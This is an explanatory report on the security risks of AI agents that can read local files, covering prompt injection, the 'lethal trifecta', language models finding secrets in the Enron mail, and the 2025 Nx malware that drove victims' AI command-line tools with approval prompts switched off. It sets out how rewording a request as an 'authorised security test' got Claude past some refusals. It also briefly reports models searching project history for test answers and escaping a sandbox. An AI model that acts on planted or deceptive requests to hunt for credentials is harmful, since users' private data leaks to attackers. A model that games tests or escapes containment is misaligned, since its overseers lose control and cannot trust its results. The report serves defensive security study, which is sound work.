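# Security Risks of AI Agents with Access to Local Files and User Data

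## What an AI agent on a personal computer can reach

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. Since 2025 several companies have released agents that work on the user's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, and mostly write and fix software. Anthropic's Claude Cowork does general office work in a folder the user picks. To be useful, these agents have to read files, run commands and fetch web pages. The same computer usually holds sensitive data, meaning credentials (passwords, keys, and tokens used in place of passwords) and private information whose disclosure would harm the user or someone else.

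An AI agent that can read most of what is on a computer also reads text written by strangers, and it can act on that text. The possible harm depends on what the agent can reach and who can influence it.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* illustrates the mechanism with a harmless request. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program (tests are short programs that check whether the main one behaves as it should). The harness, the ordinary program around the model, combines its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request into a text input. The model cannot run anything itself, so it outputs a tool call, a structured request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which reports three failures, to the model's input. On the second pass, the model outputs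 calls to read the code and its tests, and the harness adds the contents of both files to the input. On the third, the model outputs calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, and all three pass. The loop stops on the fourth pass, when the model produces plain text with no tool call. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

OpenAI's agent works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows that each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by the latest tool call and its output. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Text that the model read early on is therefore still in its input much later, when it chooses which command to run, at least until the harness condenses a long session into a summary.

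Although Codex CLI runs on the user's computer, it sends this growing input over the network to the service that runs the model, so a file's contents leave the computer as soon as the agent reads the file. Anyone who installs such an agent has accepted the model provider as a recipient, so this transfer is not yet exfiltration, which means sending data from the user's machine to a place the user did not approve.

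### The user's authority

Desktop operating systems control access mostly by user account. A program can open whatever the person who starts it can open, and so, normally, can a local agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. The same page says that Claude needs the user's permission for files outside the project folder, but an approved command can read those files too. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured. Even a sandbox, a set of limits enforced from outside the model, may still allow broad read access. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that sandboxed commands can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

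Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with operating systems in *Ring-0 by Default*. They listed 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. Eleven had carried over intact and 65, mostly protections, were missing. The title refers to the processor mode that an operating system reserves for its own core. An agent running under an ordinary account cannot rewrite that core, so the title goes too far if taken literally. The paper argues that agents have no internal equivalent of the lower privilege level at which an operating system runs untrusted programs. Whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it follows from the user's request, a web page or a downloaded add-on.

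Their experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also found that access checks are built into individual tools. A write that the file tool refused still went through the shell, the program that executes typed commands. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds and did not measure how often attacks succeed. Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, which runs the agent on the automated build servers of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The harness removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool had looser restrictions and could read the project's Anthropic key from a system file. Anthropic fixed the flaw after Microsoft reported it.

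What an agent can reach depends partly on its design. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and the only parts of the disk that code can access are the folder the user chose and a settings folder. On a Mac, the system's privacy controls may also prevent a program the user started from accessing some folders. But for the terminal agents, it is sensible to start by assuming that the agent can read whatever the user can.

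### What a home folder holds

Most of a person's data sits in the home folder, the part of the disk that belongs to their account. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analyses the source code of Shai-Hulud, malware that steals credentials from developers and build servers. The code lists more than 100 sensitive file locations, a fairly complete inventory that includes cloud credentials, keys, message stores, command histories and the settings of AI tools. The typical contents of a home folder, listed below, also include ordinary documents, mail and browser data.

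| Item | What it holds | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and downloads | Contracts, tax papers, medical letters, photographs | Commit fraud or blackmail |
| Mail and message stores | Local copies of correspondence | Read it, and look for password-reset links |
| Browser profile | History, saved passwords (usually encrypted), cookies that keep websites logged in | Enter accounts, sometimes without a password |
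| SSH keys | Files that prove the user's identity to other computers | Log in to those computers |
| Cloud tokens | Credentials for services such as AWS, Azure or Google Cloud | Copy or delete an employer's data |
| Environment files | A program's settings, often with database passwords and service keys | Open the database, or use the service at the owner's expense |
| Shell history | Commands the user typed earlier, now and then with a password in them | Learn which systems exist and how to enter them |
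| Agent settings and transcripts | Keys for connected services, and a record of what the agent read | Collect secrets from many places at once |

It is uncertain how many credentials are left on computers in this way. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, examined 6,943 machines that Shai-Hulud had compromised. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked, and each working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine (The Hacker News, 2026). That is fewer than five different secrets per machine, but 59% of the machines were build servers rather than personal computers. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* describes another GitGuardian analysis, which found an average of 150 secrets per machine in a sample of developers' computers, with a caution against treating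 this as a general rate. The repetition is probably the more useful finding, because a user who deletes a password from one file may well have left copies in several others.

Agents also create their own copies of sensitive data. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to a plain text file in the home folder so that the user can resume a session later. Anthropic states that it does not encrypt these transcripts and that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection. If a tool reads an environment file or a command prints a password, the value ends up in the transcript. GitGuardian found many secrets in history files like these.

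### Borrowed authority

Such wide reach would worry fewer people if agents acted only on their users' words. Prompt injection is the name for text in material the agent reads that the model treats as instructions, though the user did not give them. The term comes from a software developer, Simon Willison, who explains the problem in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He modelled it on SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes what someone typed into a form. Language models are useful because they follow instructions in plain language, but everything they receive arrives as one sequence of text, and they cannot reliably tell whose instructions count. A web page that the agent should merely summarise may contain a request to forward the user's mail. (Jailbreaking is something else: there the user tries to talk the model out of its own rules.)

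The OpenAI interface that Bolin describes gives each input message a role, such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight the model should give the content. But nothing in the agent loop itself prevents the model from following an instruction it reads in a file.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that someone induces to use it on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing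 file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

No check had failed, but the compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence, and Hardy attributed the accident to its inability to keep the two apart. Least privilege, the rule that a program should get only the access its task needs, would have limited the accident, because the compiler needed access to one statistics file and had received access to a whole directory. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the output file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a handle that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a handle for the output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics file, and each write would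 have to use one or the other.

A local agent resembles that compiler, but the problem is worse. Its authority comes from the user, while its instructions may come from anyone whose text it reads, and its job is open-ended. The compiler's needs were fixed and someone could have listed them, but an agent repairing a failing test might have a good reason to open an environment file if the test needs a database. It has no such reason to open the user's mail, so least privilege still rules out a great deal of access.

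### The lethal trifecta

Willison's article attributes the danger to a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker who has never touched the computer.

Suppose the program with the failing tests includes a component from the internet, and the component's description file contains a planted request to find cloud tokens and send them to some address. If the agent runs where there are no tokens or other private files, it may obey but find nothing worth taking. If it reads only files that the user wrote, it never reads the request. If it has no way to send data anywhere the attacker can read it, the model may open the token file and even copy the token into its transcript, but the attacker receives nothing. The leak requires access to private files, exposure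 to text from outside, and a way to send data to the attacker, so removing any one of them prevents it. Even with no way to send data out, the agent might still delete or damage files.

It is hard to remove any one of the three conditions, which are private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. People often use an agent because it can work with their private data, and untrusted content includes any web page, email or downloaded component. Willison considers the ways to send data out almost limitless, because even an image request or a link that the user clicks can carry data. He describes a single GitHub connector that combined all three conditions, since it could read public issues, which anyone can write, access private projects and publish changes. A local agent with a shell and an open network connection is in much the same position once the project contains a file from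 a stranger. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks since 2023, and reports that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route that data took out.

Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent dates from June 2025, and newer models resist better. Anthropic reports that on one red-teaming benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. These are a vendor's figures for its own model, but they support Willison's main point that a filter which stops most attacks is a poor defence against someone who can keep trying. Microsoft uses a lower threshold for risk than Willison does. It advises treating an automated GitHub workflow as high-risk when it combines untrusted content with any one of secrets, file-reading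 tools or outside channels.

### Four routes to harm

The trifecta describes a remote attacker who works through planted text. Sensitive data can also be leaked or damaged in other ways, and which defences work depends on how it happens.

Malware already running on a computer can start an AI agent installed there and give it a request, as in the 2025 attack on users of the software tool Nx. The malware does not need prompt injection because it can instruct the agent directly, as the user would. Blocking the agent's internet access does not contain the malware, which has its own connection.

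Text planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output can steer an agent even when the user's request is honest.

An attacker can trick a user into giving an agent a harmful instruction. Anthropic describes a controlled exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher got an employee to run a ready-made prompt that looked like an ordinary favour for a colleague. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude Code to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 retries. Because the retries all used the same prompt, the result does not give a general rate for deceived users, but the explanation applies more widely. Defences inside the model are based on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request.

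An agent can also overstep by mistake, without an attacker. Anthropic has seen its models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test and escape a sandbox to finish a task. It expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Filtering what the agent reads and teaching users to recognise suspicious emails do not prevent this. Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment helps against both mistakes and attacks, because an agent cannot leak a key it cannot reach.

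## How language models find sensitive data that conventional malware misses

Conventional malware that runs under the user's account can open the same files as an AI agent, but the two differ in what they can recognise. An infostealer, the common kind of malware that collects credentials and files from known locations and sends them out, works from a list its programmer wrote in advance. A language model can read a file that isn't on such a list and judge whether its contents are worth stealing. This ability adds very little for passwords saved in a browser, but it may be the only way to find a medical letter or a record of a quarrel between business partners, short of a person reading everything.

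### Fixed paths and text patterns

An infostealer's list of browser password locations is easy to write, because each browser stores saved passwords in the same place on almost every computer. *Under the Hood of BlotchyQuasar* (2025), an analysis of a remote-access program that criminals used in Latin America, reproduces code that assembles the locations of Chrome's and Edge's login databases. *Lazarus Group Targets Crypto-Wallets and Financial Data while employing new Tradecrafts* (2025) describes a more general stealer, which contains a table of the details it needs for each browser on Windows, Linux and macOS. It looks up the right entry, copies the login database, decrypts the passwords and collects any saved card details.

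This method is hard to beat for stealing credentials kept in standard places. Copying a few small files takes almost no time and costs almost nothing per victim, and the program does the same thing on every machine. It misses passwords saved elsewhere, such as in a draft email.

Conventional tools can find some sensitive data by searching text for patterns. Cloud keys often begin with fixed letters and have a fixed length. The last digit of a card number is a checksum of the others, so a program can rule out nine in ten random numbers. A regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, can match the format of such data. Some scanners also flag any string that looks random enough to be a key.

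### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the tool flags, so misses lower it.

precision = correct finds ÷ everything the tool flagged

recall = correct finds ÷ everything there was to find

Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials that one organisation's web applications were sending to visitors' browsers. TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, flagged 79 strings, of which 71 were among the 194 credentials (90% precision, 37% recall). SecretFinder found 63 of the credentials but also raised 1,402 false alarms, so its precision was about 4%.

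Broad patterns tend to produce results like SecretFinder's. Building SecretBench, a public benchmark, involved running 761 regular expressions over 818 code projects, which produced 97,479 matches. Manual checks confirmed 15,084 of them, a precision of 15%. Narrower rules give fewer alarms, but those may still be false. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), one scanner flagged only ten strings in 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, and all ten were harmless. Six were copies of a sample address from documentation. Four projects are too few to give a general rate, but the errors are typical, because a sample password has the same form as a real one.

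False alarms matter more when a person has to check them than when a program can. A program can try a few hundred suspected passwords automatically, but if a person has to open and read each flagged document, a precision of 4% makes the tool nearly useless.

### Recognition by form and by meaning

Software can recognise card numbers, social security numbers and most cloud keys by their format. Passwords are harder to recognise because they can be any string, and often only the surrounding sentence identifies them. Secrets such as an affair or a planned resignation have no set format. Keyword searches for them are unreliable because words such as "love" and "interview" also appear in many harmless messages, and people with something to hide tend to avoid the obvious words. Finding these secrets requires understanding what the messages mean, sometimes by putting several together.

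Credentials can also end up in places where their format is less useful for finding them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new instructions and code. Developers sometimes write credentials into the plain-language instructions, which detectors built for source code do not cover. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) searches the source files of scientific papers for leaks. It uses language models for a similar reason, since pattern matching misses leaks that depend on context.

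### Passwords in the Enron mail

The most detailed comparison is by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They assumed that an attacker already controls a victim's computer and asked how much more the attacker could get out of it with a language model. They tested this mainly on the Enron dataset, about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the American energy company. They compared language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a conventional commercial service that searches for data such as card numbers and passwords.

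Google's service found just over 300 passwords at nearly 70% precision, while a language model found over 600 at more than 95% precision. Since both searched the same mail, the model's recall was at least about twice as high. The model also did better on card numbers and social security numbers.

It cost much more, though. The conventional service processed the whole dataset for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost roughly $60 to $100. Whether the model is worth its price depends on the value of the additional passwords, so the break-even price is the extra cost divided by the extra finds:

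($60 − $1.50) ÷ (600 − 300) ≈ $0.20

($100 − $1.50) ÷ (600 − 300) ≈ $0.33

The paper's break-even price is $0.40 per password. The rounded figures only approximate this, presumably because they differ a little from the exact costs and counts. For card numbers, which the conventional service already finds fairly well, the break-even price is $4.48. Both calculations assume that weeding out false alarms costs nothing, which favours the conventional service because a larger share of what it flagged was wrong. Even so, the first 300 passwords cost about half a cent each and the next 300 cost 20 to 40 cents each, so an attacker would want to run the cheaper tool first.

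Enron's employees wrote these emails more than twenty years ago, and people send fewer passwords by email now. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the absolute counts and recommend focusing on the difference between the tools. The emails have also long been public, so the models may have been trained on some of them, which could somewhat inflate the models' results.

The language model's advantage over conventional tools is larger in some languages other than English. The researchers translated 1,000 of the documents, half of them containing a password, into other languages. Google's service did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but it found only 233 passwords in Japanese, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and only 21 in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin. The number the language model found varied by no more than 6% across languages. Conventional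 tools need someone to write rules for each language and each country's identity numbers, which a multilingual model doesn't require.

### Secrets that no single message contains

In the next Enron test, the researchers looked for information that a search pattern cannot describe. They sorted the mail into 150 collections, one per employee, and gave each to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without mentioning affairs, they asked it to describe everyone the employee was writing to. For one employee, the model described a woman who appeared to be his wife, based on affectionate messages about groceries and errands. It also described a colleague with whom he exchanged flirtatious messages and arranged secret meetings. It concluded that he was having an extramarital affair, which the researchers say was correct.

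No single email had to mention the affair. Inferring it required combining different messages to learn that one correspondent was the wife and another was not. A search for romantic words would also have returned the emails to the wife.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model they tried that could find the affair reliably, and running it over the whole dataset would have cost several thousand dollars. The result is also a single case. It shows that a 2024 model could make such an inference, but it gives no recall, because nobody knows how many other damaging secrets the mail contains, and no precision for the model's other descriptions. An attacker who sent blackmail letters on the strength of such output might often accuse people of things they had not done. (Some might pay anyway.)

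The researchers also ran an experimental Gemini model over 680 recorded Enron phone calls, about 23 hours of talk, for at most $15. It flagged three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, including one in which two men discussed inventing a reason to take a power plant out of service. The researchers then gave all the transcripts to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for anything that would embarrass the employees personally, which cost less than $2. One call it found was similar to the planned resignation. An employee hoped for an interview elsewhere and wanted to go home to look after his ailing father. The call also mentioned his daughters' education and a colleague's reported pay. None of these details is a credential, but they would have interested his employer.

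### Photographs and scanned pages

Many people photograph documents instead of typing them out, and a text scanner cannot read photographs. One of the paper's co-authors supplied 540 pictures taken with his phone during 2024. An openly available model described each picture, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The two models recovered relatives' names, dates of birth, addresses and professions from scanned papers. They also used what was visible in the pictures to work out where he had travelled, and found medical information about him on an invoice. The pictures came from one man's phone and the paper does not call them representative, but family photo folders that include a few scanned forms are fairly common.

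A search of random pictures from the internet went much worse. The researchers drew a million images from LAION, a public collection of about five billion, and had another open model look for sensitive ones. It flagged 210 images as financial. Most were stock photos or similar images, such as pictures of mock credit cards, and only 12 contained real financial information, a precision of just under 6%. At an estimated one cent per image, the search costs $10,000, or more than $800 for each real find. Sensitive pictures are very rare in a random sample of the web, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than finds. They are probably more common on a personal computer, where some photographs show the owner's own papers.

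The scanned documents allowed a clearer comparison. In March 2025 the US government released 2,343 files on the assassination of President Kennedy, containing 83,741 pages of typescript, handwriting and pictures. A language model that looked at the page images reported 767 different social security numbers. The researchers checked them by hand and found 708 correct, a precision of 92%. The conventional method found 142. It uses Tesseract, a popular free program, to convert the page images into text, which a data-loss scanner then searches.

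The combination of Tesseract and the scanner lost social security numbers at both steps. Tesseract transcribed only 369 of them correctly, so no scanner could have found more than that. The scanner then missed more than half of the 369, partly because it relies on nearby words such as "social security number" to tell these numbers from others. If Tesseract garbled those words or moved them away from the number, the scanner could not use them to identify it. Although social security numbers have a very regular format, the model still had an advantage here because it read the page as a whole.

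### Data behind a login

Some sensitive data is stored only on websites where the user is logged in. Infostealers often send the login cookies to the attacker, but websites have added checks to stop someone from using a cookie on another machine. Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that leaves the cookies on the user's computer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro access to a Facebook test account, and it read the account's private messages and pictures and sent a message. When its commands failed, it used the error messages to correct them. A conventional program could follow the same steps, but its author would have to rewrite it whenever the site changed its layout.

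Web servers present a similar obstacle, since a well-run server does not store passwords in readable form. An attacker who controls the server can still change the login code to record passwords as people type them, but every application handles logins differently. Given the same instructions each time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right place and made the change in all five applications the researchers tried, though it failed to restart one of them. The sample is small, but the applications used four programming languages, and a fixed script would have had trouble with that variety.

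### What an attack is worth

To explain why criminals did not already tailor their attacks in this way, Carlini and colleagues use a simple equation:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack

Conventional malware has a high one-time development cost, so an attack has to reach many victims to be profitable. Studying each victim individually takes too much human labour, so the attacker looks for something that nearly everyone has and will pay for. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and sells them the key, so its author doesn't need to know what the files contain. A language model could raise the profit per victim by finding the item each person most wants to keep private.

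The profit per victim in the equation accounts for the cost of running the model. The Enron password search costs between 40 and 67 cents per mailbox ($60 to $100 divided by 150). If the "several thousand dollars" for the affair search means $3,000, that search costs $20 per mailbox. The attacker pays for every mailbox, including those of people with nothing to hide. If the search found one affair among the 150 employees, the attacker would have to make $3,000 from it to cover the cost of the model.

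A model can also reduce the cost of finding weaknesses. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions (small programs that add features to the browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, but the researchers did not consider this profitable either, because each extension had so few users.

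They argue that a model's unreliability hardly matters to an attacker. If one attempt in ten fails, the attacker loses a tenth of the revenue. That holds for attempts that fail silently and cost little, but not for the LAION images, where 12 finds required a search and a manual check of 210 images.

In May 2025, they judged that these attacks were feasible but mostly still too expensive to make money. They expected that to change, because GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. They noted that the cost of a given level of performance had dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years, depending on the task. If the affair search became 100 times cheaper, it would cost about 20 cents per mailbox.

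### Newer measurements

Results from 2025 and 2026 tests of secret detection are less one-sided than the Enron result. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 3,000 strings from SecretBench, each with 200 characters of the surrounding code, and asked whether each string was a real secret. The model reached 82% precision and 86% recall without examples, and 93% precision and 95% recall with a few worked examples in its input.

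Half of these 3,000 strings were real secrets, though, a higher share than real searches turn up. GPT-4o, when given examples, wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless strings. In the full SecretBench collection, where harmless strings outnumber secrets by more than five to one, the same error rates would lower its precision to about 72%, still far better than the 15% of the patterns alone. Regular expressions had also selected every string beforehand, so the test measures how well a model sorts what the patterns caught, not whether it would find secrets they missed.

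Simply prompting a model may not beat a good scanner. *Argus* (2025) compared how well several tools could tell whether suspected secrets were genuine. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, scored 67.0%, below the commercial scanner SpectralOps (69.1%) but above the popular scanners Gitleaks (61.9%) and TruffleHog (57.7%).

Gorijala's test of exposed web credentials included a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found 166 of the 194 credentials with 30 false alarms. This is not a fair measure of the model, because Gorijala had used its output to compile the list of 194. The scanner results are more informative. SecretSifter, which uses hand-written rules and checks the text around each match, found 151 with 24 false alarms. Gorijala wrote SecretSifter himself, and all the websites belonged to one organisation, but the other scanners also improved when he gave them suitable rules.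 On a subset of 129 credentials, six added patterns raised TruffleHog's recall from 7% to 50%. Patterns can therefore close much of the gap with the model once someone knows what the credentials on a system look like. A human analyst who went through the code found 27 of the 194 credentials that Claude and all nine scanners had missed.

Prices have fallen as Carlini and colleagues predicted, at least for simple searches. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model that finds personal data and credentials so that the owner can remove them. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so there is no fee per document and no text leaves the machine. On a collection of credentials in program code, it had a recall of 96.5% and a precision of 75%, counted by word fragments.

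In a further test, Privacy Filter depended heavily on context. It caught 71% of credentials when a phrase just before them identified them, 42% when the phrase came afterwards, and 36% when there was no phrase. It also had trouble when an early message introduced a code word for an account number and the number itself appeared much later, and it missed the number more often as the distance grew. It found 96% of the items that followed an identifying phrase in English, but only 72% to 82% in eleven other languages. A cheap local model can therefore do much of the password search that cost $60 in 2025. It would probably have more trouble finding the affair, which required connecting remarks in many separate emails, because Privacy Filter already struggles to connect two remarks in one text.

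### Where conventional malware is still better

In the Enron test, the researchers gave the model the mail to read, but malware on a real computer must first choose which files to read. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) tested that step with a laboratory prototype that used two open models from OpenAI. The researchers hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred ordinary ones and had each model choose from the list of file names. On a simulated personal computer, the larger model found 83% of the sensitive files on average and the smaller one 78%. On an industrial controller, where a sensitive file may look like an ordinary settings file, the figures were 48% and 38%. The file names on the personal computer made the task easier, since they included a tax return and a list of the family's social security numbers labelled as such. The models would have had no way to tell from the name that a scan called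 "IMG_2041" was sensitive.

Unlike an infostealer, which copies the browser's login database every time without having to guess, a language model can refuse. The larger model in *Ransomware 3.0* often refused. When the program asked it for code to print the contents of the chosen files, it complied and succeeded in only 20% of the runs on the personal computer, against 90% for the smaller model. Its refusals did not stop the attack, because later steps could still copy or encrypt the files it had already named. Refusals were rarer in the Kennedy test, where the researchers told the model that they wanted to remove personal data. It declined 1,067 of the 83,741 pages.

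How fast an attack runs and how easily it is detected depend on how much the model reads. In one monitored run, the *Ransomware 3.0* prototype had chosen its files within 43 seconds. It caused little disk activity and sent less than 30 kilobytes per second over the network, mostly requests to the model. An average run used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), which the researchers priced at $0.70. These figures stay low when the model reads only a list of file names. To find evidence of an affair or a photographed invoice, it has to go through the contents of thousands of messages or pictures. Sending those contents to a server takes time, and network monitoring may detect the transfer. Running the model on the victim's machine instead uses that machine's processor and memory.

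Malware can also steal data in bulk without judging which of it is sensitive. Ransomware gangs already copy gigabytes of files and threaten to publish them without knowing exactly what they contain. Each of the 53,896 infostealer logs in *Tracking What Works* (2026) records what the malware took from one machine, including the victim's browsing history and a list of the files on the system. A criminal can later have a model search such material on the criminal's own computer, where the victim cannot notice and the criminal can try again if the model refuses. For text, a model on the victim's machine is therefore often convenient rather than necessary. It is more useful when there is too much data to copy unnoticed, or when the data is behind a login that works only on that machine.

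It therefore makes sense for an attacker to collect standard credentials from their fixed paths first, search the remaining files with pattern matching, and use a model only where both methods fail. The model's cost matters less if the victim already has an AI agent installed, because its use is then billed to the victim's subscription.

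## Malware that used AI tools on victims' computers

One of the first documented attacks to use its victims' own AI agents spread on 26 and 27 August 2025 through Nx, a popular tool for building and testing software. The attack leaked more than 2,000 credentials, but the AI agents contributed fewer than 100 of the working ones. An ordinary script took most of the rest, using much the same methods as any infostealer.

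### How the Nx attack worked

Programmers download Nx from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Installing a package can also run a script written by its publisher, with the installing user's permissions. People install Nx packages about six million times a week, so anyone able to publish under the project's name could run code on many computers.

The attacker gained that ability by stealing the project's npm token. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, traces the theft to an automated GitHub check that read the titles of proposed changes. The check ran with the project's permissions even when a stranger had made the proposal, and it pasted the title into a command. The attacker proposed a change whose title contained commands, and the check ran them. Those commands obtained a token with write access to the project. The attacker used that token to start the publishing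 process with an altered script, which sent out the npm token. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the flaw entered the project on 21 August, and a security researcher publicly described it the same day. The Nx team tried to withdraw the check on 22 August, but it remained accessible, and the attacker used it on 24 August.

Two days later the attacker published 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages in about two hours. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that the install script stopped at once on Windows. On a Mac or Linux machine, it collected the login token of GitHub's command-line tool, the npm settings file and all environment variables. These variables are settings that the operating system passes to programs, and they often include keys.

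The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran each one it found with a request to search the disk and list the paths of interesting files. It also switched off their approval prompts, which normally let the user approve or refuse an action before the harness carries it out. The AI tools only made the list, and the script itself opened the listed files, encoded their contents and added them to the credentials it already had.

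The script used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository, a project folder that anyone can read, in the victim's account and uploaded the data there. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attacker chose GitHub to avoid setting up a server that investigators could trace. Few companies would block GitHub, because developers' computers contact it all day. Finally, the script vandalized the computer by adding a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens.

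npm removed the malicious versions after about four hours. They had lacked the signature that shows where a package comes from, which is how the Nx team recognised them, but npm lets people install unsigned packages anyway.

### What the script took and what the AI tools added

Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public in this first wave. GitGuardian (2025) recovered 1,079 repositories containing at least one secret and found 2,349 different secrets, about half of which still worked. Both figures exclude an unknown number of people who ran the malware without being logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, because the script then had no token to upload anything with.

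Each of the 1,700 users lost at least a GitHub token, which the script obtained with one standard command. The attacker needed only these tokens, not AI, to do most of the later damage. GitHub quickly took down the public repositories, but this did not revoke the leaked tokens, and Wiz found that almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. On 28 August the attacker began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts and more than 6,700 repositories, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories containing 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid. From 31 August the attacker used two more compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

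The AI part of the attack failed at several points. Only about half the victims had one of the three tools installed according to Wiz, and a third according to GitGuardian. Some installed tools didn't work because they had run out of credit or were waiting for the user to confirm a setting. Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool works by default only in the folder it starts in. Many other searches, with all three tools, covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

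In two companies' analyses, the AI search worked in only a minority of cases. GitGuardian looked at 366 systems on which the script had tried to use an AI tool and found that 95 had produced the list. Wiz found files from 225 users in a sample of somewhat more than a thousand. This is a higher share of all victims than GitGuardian's figures imply, possibly because the companies had different samples and counted different things.

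The search also yielded very little when it worked. Wiz examined over 20,000 files that the AI tools had listed and the script had uploaded, and found fewer than 100 different working secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 1,100 working credentials that GitGuardian counted in the whole first wave, and less than a twentieth of the more than 2,000 verified secrets that Wiz counted. The earliest version of the request asked for cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency. The counts cover only credentials, and some of the files may have contained other private information, which nobody has counted.

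*NX Breach*, by Nichols of the security company Deepwatch, examines five samples of the stolen data. One contained a refusal from Gemini, which warned that the search could expose the user's private financial information. Two contained refusals from Amazon Q, which was running one of Anthropic's Claude models. In the sample where Gemini refused, the script had already copied the user's Gemini key from the environment variables. Other stolen items included GitHub and npm tokens, OpenAI keys and secret keys for the payment service Stripe. A refusal therefore did little to help the victim, though five samples are too few to show how often models refused.

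### Four versions of one request

The attacker rewrote the request several times during the two hours of publishing. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025), head of research at the security company Safety, compared 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four different requests. He ran each request on one Mac, with Gemini and with Claude, using the same settings as the malware to turn off approval prompts.

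| What the request asked for | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Files connected with cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Listed 37,810 files and worked in every run | Refused in every run |
| Text files, for what it called an authorised security test | Found nothing in one run and about 408,000 files in another | Listed 181,071 files |
| Text and configuration files, with no reason given | Failed in every run | Worked in 2 of 10 runs, once listing 587 files |
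| Configuration files on a Linux system, without program code | Found nothing at first, then created a list in 2 of 5 runs | Listed 89 files |

The results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Claude refused to look for wallets and private keys, but it made a far longer list when the request mentioned a security test and asked for text files in general. But that wording did not reliably prevent refusals. Wiz found that it led to more refusals among the real victims, and one of the Amazon Q refusals in Nichols' samples was a response to it. Turning off the approval prompts did not affect refusals, because refusals come from the model and those settings only control whether the harness asks the user for approval.

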